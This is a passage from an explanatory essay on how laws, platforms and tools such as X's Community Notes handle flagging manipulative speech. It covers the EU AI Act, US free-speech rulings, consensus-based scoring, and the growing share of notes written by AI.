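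The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation, but only by AI systems. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. A chatbot that tricks lonely users into handing over their savings could break this law, but the Act doesn't prohibit a columnist from misleading readers with selective statistics or require anyone to flag the column.

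In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A private flagger can therefore apply a partisan definition, and a platform can act on it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions about what to show as protected expression. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes the ruling's statement that the government's role is not to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". On this view, even if NewsGuard is biased, the FTC isn't entitled to fix the bias.

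Officials also can't get around this limit by threatening intermediaries. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce third parties into suppressing speech they dislike. Officials may still try to persuade, but persuasion is often hard to distinguish from coercion, and people who think officials crossed the line may struggle to get a ruling. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the contacts caused their injuries, so it didn't decide whether the contacts were lawful.

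In January 2025, President Trump signed an order forbidding federal employees to abridge Americans' speech unconstitutionally. But in April 2026, Techdirt reported that a court had ruled that Pam Bondi, who was or had recently been his attorney general, violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms remove speech. An order that restates the Constitution adds little protection if the officials it binds also decide when it applies.

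The government can also influence definitions as a customer. FDD describes a July 2025 order directing agencies to avoid buying language models that favour "ideological dogmas". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their contracts. A developer that wants federal business may have to guess what officials will count as dogma and, to be safe, could change its model for every customer.

### What the safeguards can and can't do

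Publishing the definition is the easiest safeguard, and it would work well against the city's rule about confidence in public services because residents could see the rule's flaws. It wouldn't expose a model that didn't follow the published rule or a moderator who enforced it selectively. Publication also helps propagandists somewhat, though usually less than it helps the public.

Annotators from opposing camps can catch partisan labels, but requiring them to agree can make the tool miss manipulation. Suppose that supporters of parties A and B both label 100 posts from each party. Each camp marks 40 of the other party's posts as manipulative and 10 of its own party's, and those 10 are among the 40 that its opponents marked. If a flag requires both camps to agree, the tool flags 10 posts from each party and ignores the 30 from each that only the opposing camp marked. If party A was in fact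 more manipulative, the rule would hide that. And if one camp refused to mark any of its own party's posts, that party would get no flags.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people challenge. Suppose a platform wrongly demotes 1,000 posts, 5% of the writers appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The platform corrects 40 mistakes and leaves 960. It could find more by having people review a random sample of all flags. Even then, a reviewer who applied the city's definition would correctly conclude that the post about the lead tests broke the rule, so people need a way to challenge the rule as well as the verdict.

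Outside audits can find patterns that no individual writer would see. Swap tests and separate error rates for each party are good tools for this, but auditors need access to the system and freedom to publish. An auditor who depends on the platform for next year's contract has a conflict of interest, as does any researcher with a single funder.

Another approach is to let users choose their own filters, so they can leave a flagger they distrust. Bluesky, a social network, lets users subscribe to labelling services that other people run. This limits the damage from any one captured service, as long as the platform doesn't push everyone towards a default. But it mostly protects readers, because a writer can't opt out of a filter that a million other people have chosen. Readers may also prefer filters that don't flag their own side's propaganda.

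### Approval by people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021, is the largest test of another safeguard, in which nothing appears until people with different views approve it. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the people who built Community Notes said that many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. The notes add factual context to posts but don't label manipulation, so their record is evidence about the approval rule, not about how well people would agree on manipulation flags.

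The system works in five steps:

1. A person or an AI writer proposes a short note on a post, usually with links to sources.
2. Contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their ratings of other notes. Nobody tells it who is on the left or right.
4. The algorithm separates support that comes from a shared viewpoint from support that doesn't.
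5. X shows the note to everyone if the second kind of support is high enough.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for a predicted rating:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. If they match, their product is positive and explains part of the good rating. The algorithm fits these values to all the ratings, and a note usually needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear.

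In this invented example, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and their viewpoints are either 0.5 or −0.5:

| Ratings | Overall support | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 raters on one side say "helpful" and all 10 on the other say "not helpful" | 90% | 0.2 | 1.0 | Not shown |
| 80% of raters on each side say "helpful" | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the supporters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the opponents. Viewpoint explains the whole difference, so adding another thousand supporters wouldn't help the note. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, and a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

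The rule addresses a documented problem. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited* (2026) reports that contributors tend to call the other side's posts misleading and to prefer notes from their own side. But the rule doesn't produce equal numbers of notes for each party. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites research in which Republicans' posts were more likely than Democrats' to be labeled misleading, a gap that biased raters alone couldn't explain.

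### Coverage, speed and gaming

Requiring agreement leaves most posts without a note. Truong and colleagues report that, up to January 2025, X displayed a note on only 13.55% of the posts for which one was proposed, after an average delay of 26 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives a lower average of 15 hours, but a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by then.

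A few very slow notes raise these averages. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that human notes got a verdict a median of 6.3 hours after they were written, compared with a mean of about 22. Readers also have to wait for someone to write the note. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that this typically took another six or seven hours.

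Some proposed notes should be rejected, so low coverage isn't entirely bad. To estimate how many helpful notes the algorithm rejects, Truong and colleagues ran it on simulated ratings for which they knew each note's true quality. When every rater rated every note, it rejected only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings, it rejected more than 40% of them in every scenario, even though all the raters were honest. A shortage of ratings therefore seems to be a large part of the problem.

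Organised groups can also distort the results. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work for X, estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. X has since added countermeasures. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, dishonest raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. The simulations may not include all of X's defences, but they suggest that the agreement rule protects better against a large partisan majority than against a small, disciplined group.

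When a note does appear, it seems to slow the post's spread. One study found that reposts fell by 46% afterwards. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared posts that got a visible note with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and found no clear sign that correction reduced users' later misleading posts.

### When AI writes the notes

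*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this division of labour in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X, describes how it works. A new AI writer must first submit 50 test notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on a score, which X calculates by subtracting the writer's rejected notes from its accepted ones and dividing by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

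The number of AI notes rose from 93 in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, according to R Street. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In June, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI writers, while 30% had notes only from people.

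R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. This comparison favors the AI writers, because they mostly choose from posts where users have already asked for a note. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared notes on the same posts. X displayed only 13% of their AI writer's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually arrived later and so got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

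Approval also differed by political leaning. After adjusting for differences between raters and between notes, Li and Bakker estimated that the AI notes were about 0.10 ahead on a 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 ahead among right-leaning ones. Right-leaning raters may have trusted the AI's sources less, or the notes may have had a slight political tilt.

The raters still control which notes appear, but they have less control over which posts get a note drafted. The Community Writer uses a model to predict whether a post will end up with an approved note, and skips many of the posts that seem unlikely to. It also deletes some of its notes after as few as three ratings. This saves the volunteers a lot of time. But a misleading post could get no draft because the model predicts that raters will split along party lines, and an auditor would then have no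 rejected note to count.

X's team now runs both the scoring algorithm and the account that writes the most notes, so it could influence both how notes are written and how they are scored. There is no evidence that it has done so to serve X's interests. The team has also published the code for both, along with the notes and ratings, which let outsiders discover that a small number of accounts write most of the notes. An auditor could also run the selection model on similar posts from each party and compare how many it skips.

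Manipulation flags would probably be harder to approve this way. When raters rejected AI notes, their most common reason was that the post didn't need one. R Street gives examples of accurate notes that missed a joke or corrected a detail irrelevant to the post's argument. A flagger has to judge rhetoric all the time, so it would have more chances to make this mistake.

Opponents can also agree on something false. *Community Notes by X* objects that consensus between left and right is only a proxy for quality. A note reflecting a prejudice that both sides share against a small minority could pass easily, and a correct note could fail because it embarrasses one side.

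### One standard, many or none

A single accountable standard is much easier for writers to deal with than many private ones. A journalist whose article is flagged can read one rule, appeal to one body and cite that body's earlier decisions. With fifty private flaggers, she might have to argue with all fifty, and most would owe her no explanation. Researchers can also measure a single standard's error rate, and voters or courts can force it to change.

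But a single standard gives anyone who wants to capture it a single target. The people who design it can't choose who will run it after the next election. The FTC's power to review mergers ended up limiting which news ratings the largest advertising groups could use, though it was never meant as a power over such ratings. Courts may eventually reverse this, but NewsGuard could lose a lot of business while it waits.

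Competing flaggers avoid this danger, because no one group controls them all. Comparing them also exposes their biases. If a conservative flagger and a progressive one both mark a sentence, readers have better reason to look at it closely, and if only one does, they can ask why. People can also choose a definition that suits them, which makes sense because even philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

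However, many of these flaggers might run on the same few language models and make the same mistakes, so there could be less competition than there appears to be. People may also choose the flagger that favors their side. And a government can weaken a whole market by pressuring its customers, as the advertising settlements show. Competition works best when the flaggers use different models, publish their error rates for each party and let readers compare their answers easily.

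One argument for not flagging manipulation at all is that a tool usually can't detect what a writer intended or what an article left out. When manipulation is rare, most flags may be wrong. Any system that reliably finds "manipulative" speech would also help a government find its critics. Narrower rules already cover many of the worst cases. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, suggests reserving criminal law for harms such as fraud, impersonation, coercion and electoral interference, which are much easier to define.

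This argument is convincing when flaggers are used to remove or hide posts. It is weaker when a reader has asked for a highlight, which silences nobody and can name a technique without claiming that the writer is manipulative. Giving up public flaggers also would not stop governments and platforms from sorting speech in private, as the leaked Chinese database shows. It is probably safest to let platforms remove posts only for conduct that someone can prove, such as running fake accounts or hiding a payment, and to leave judgements about manipulation to tools that readers choose.
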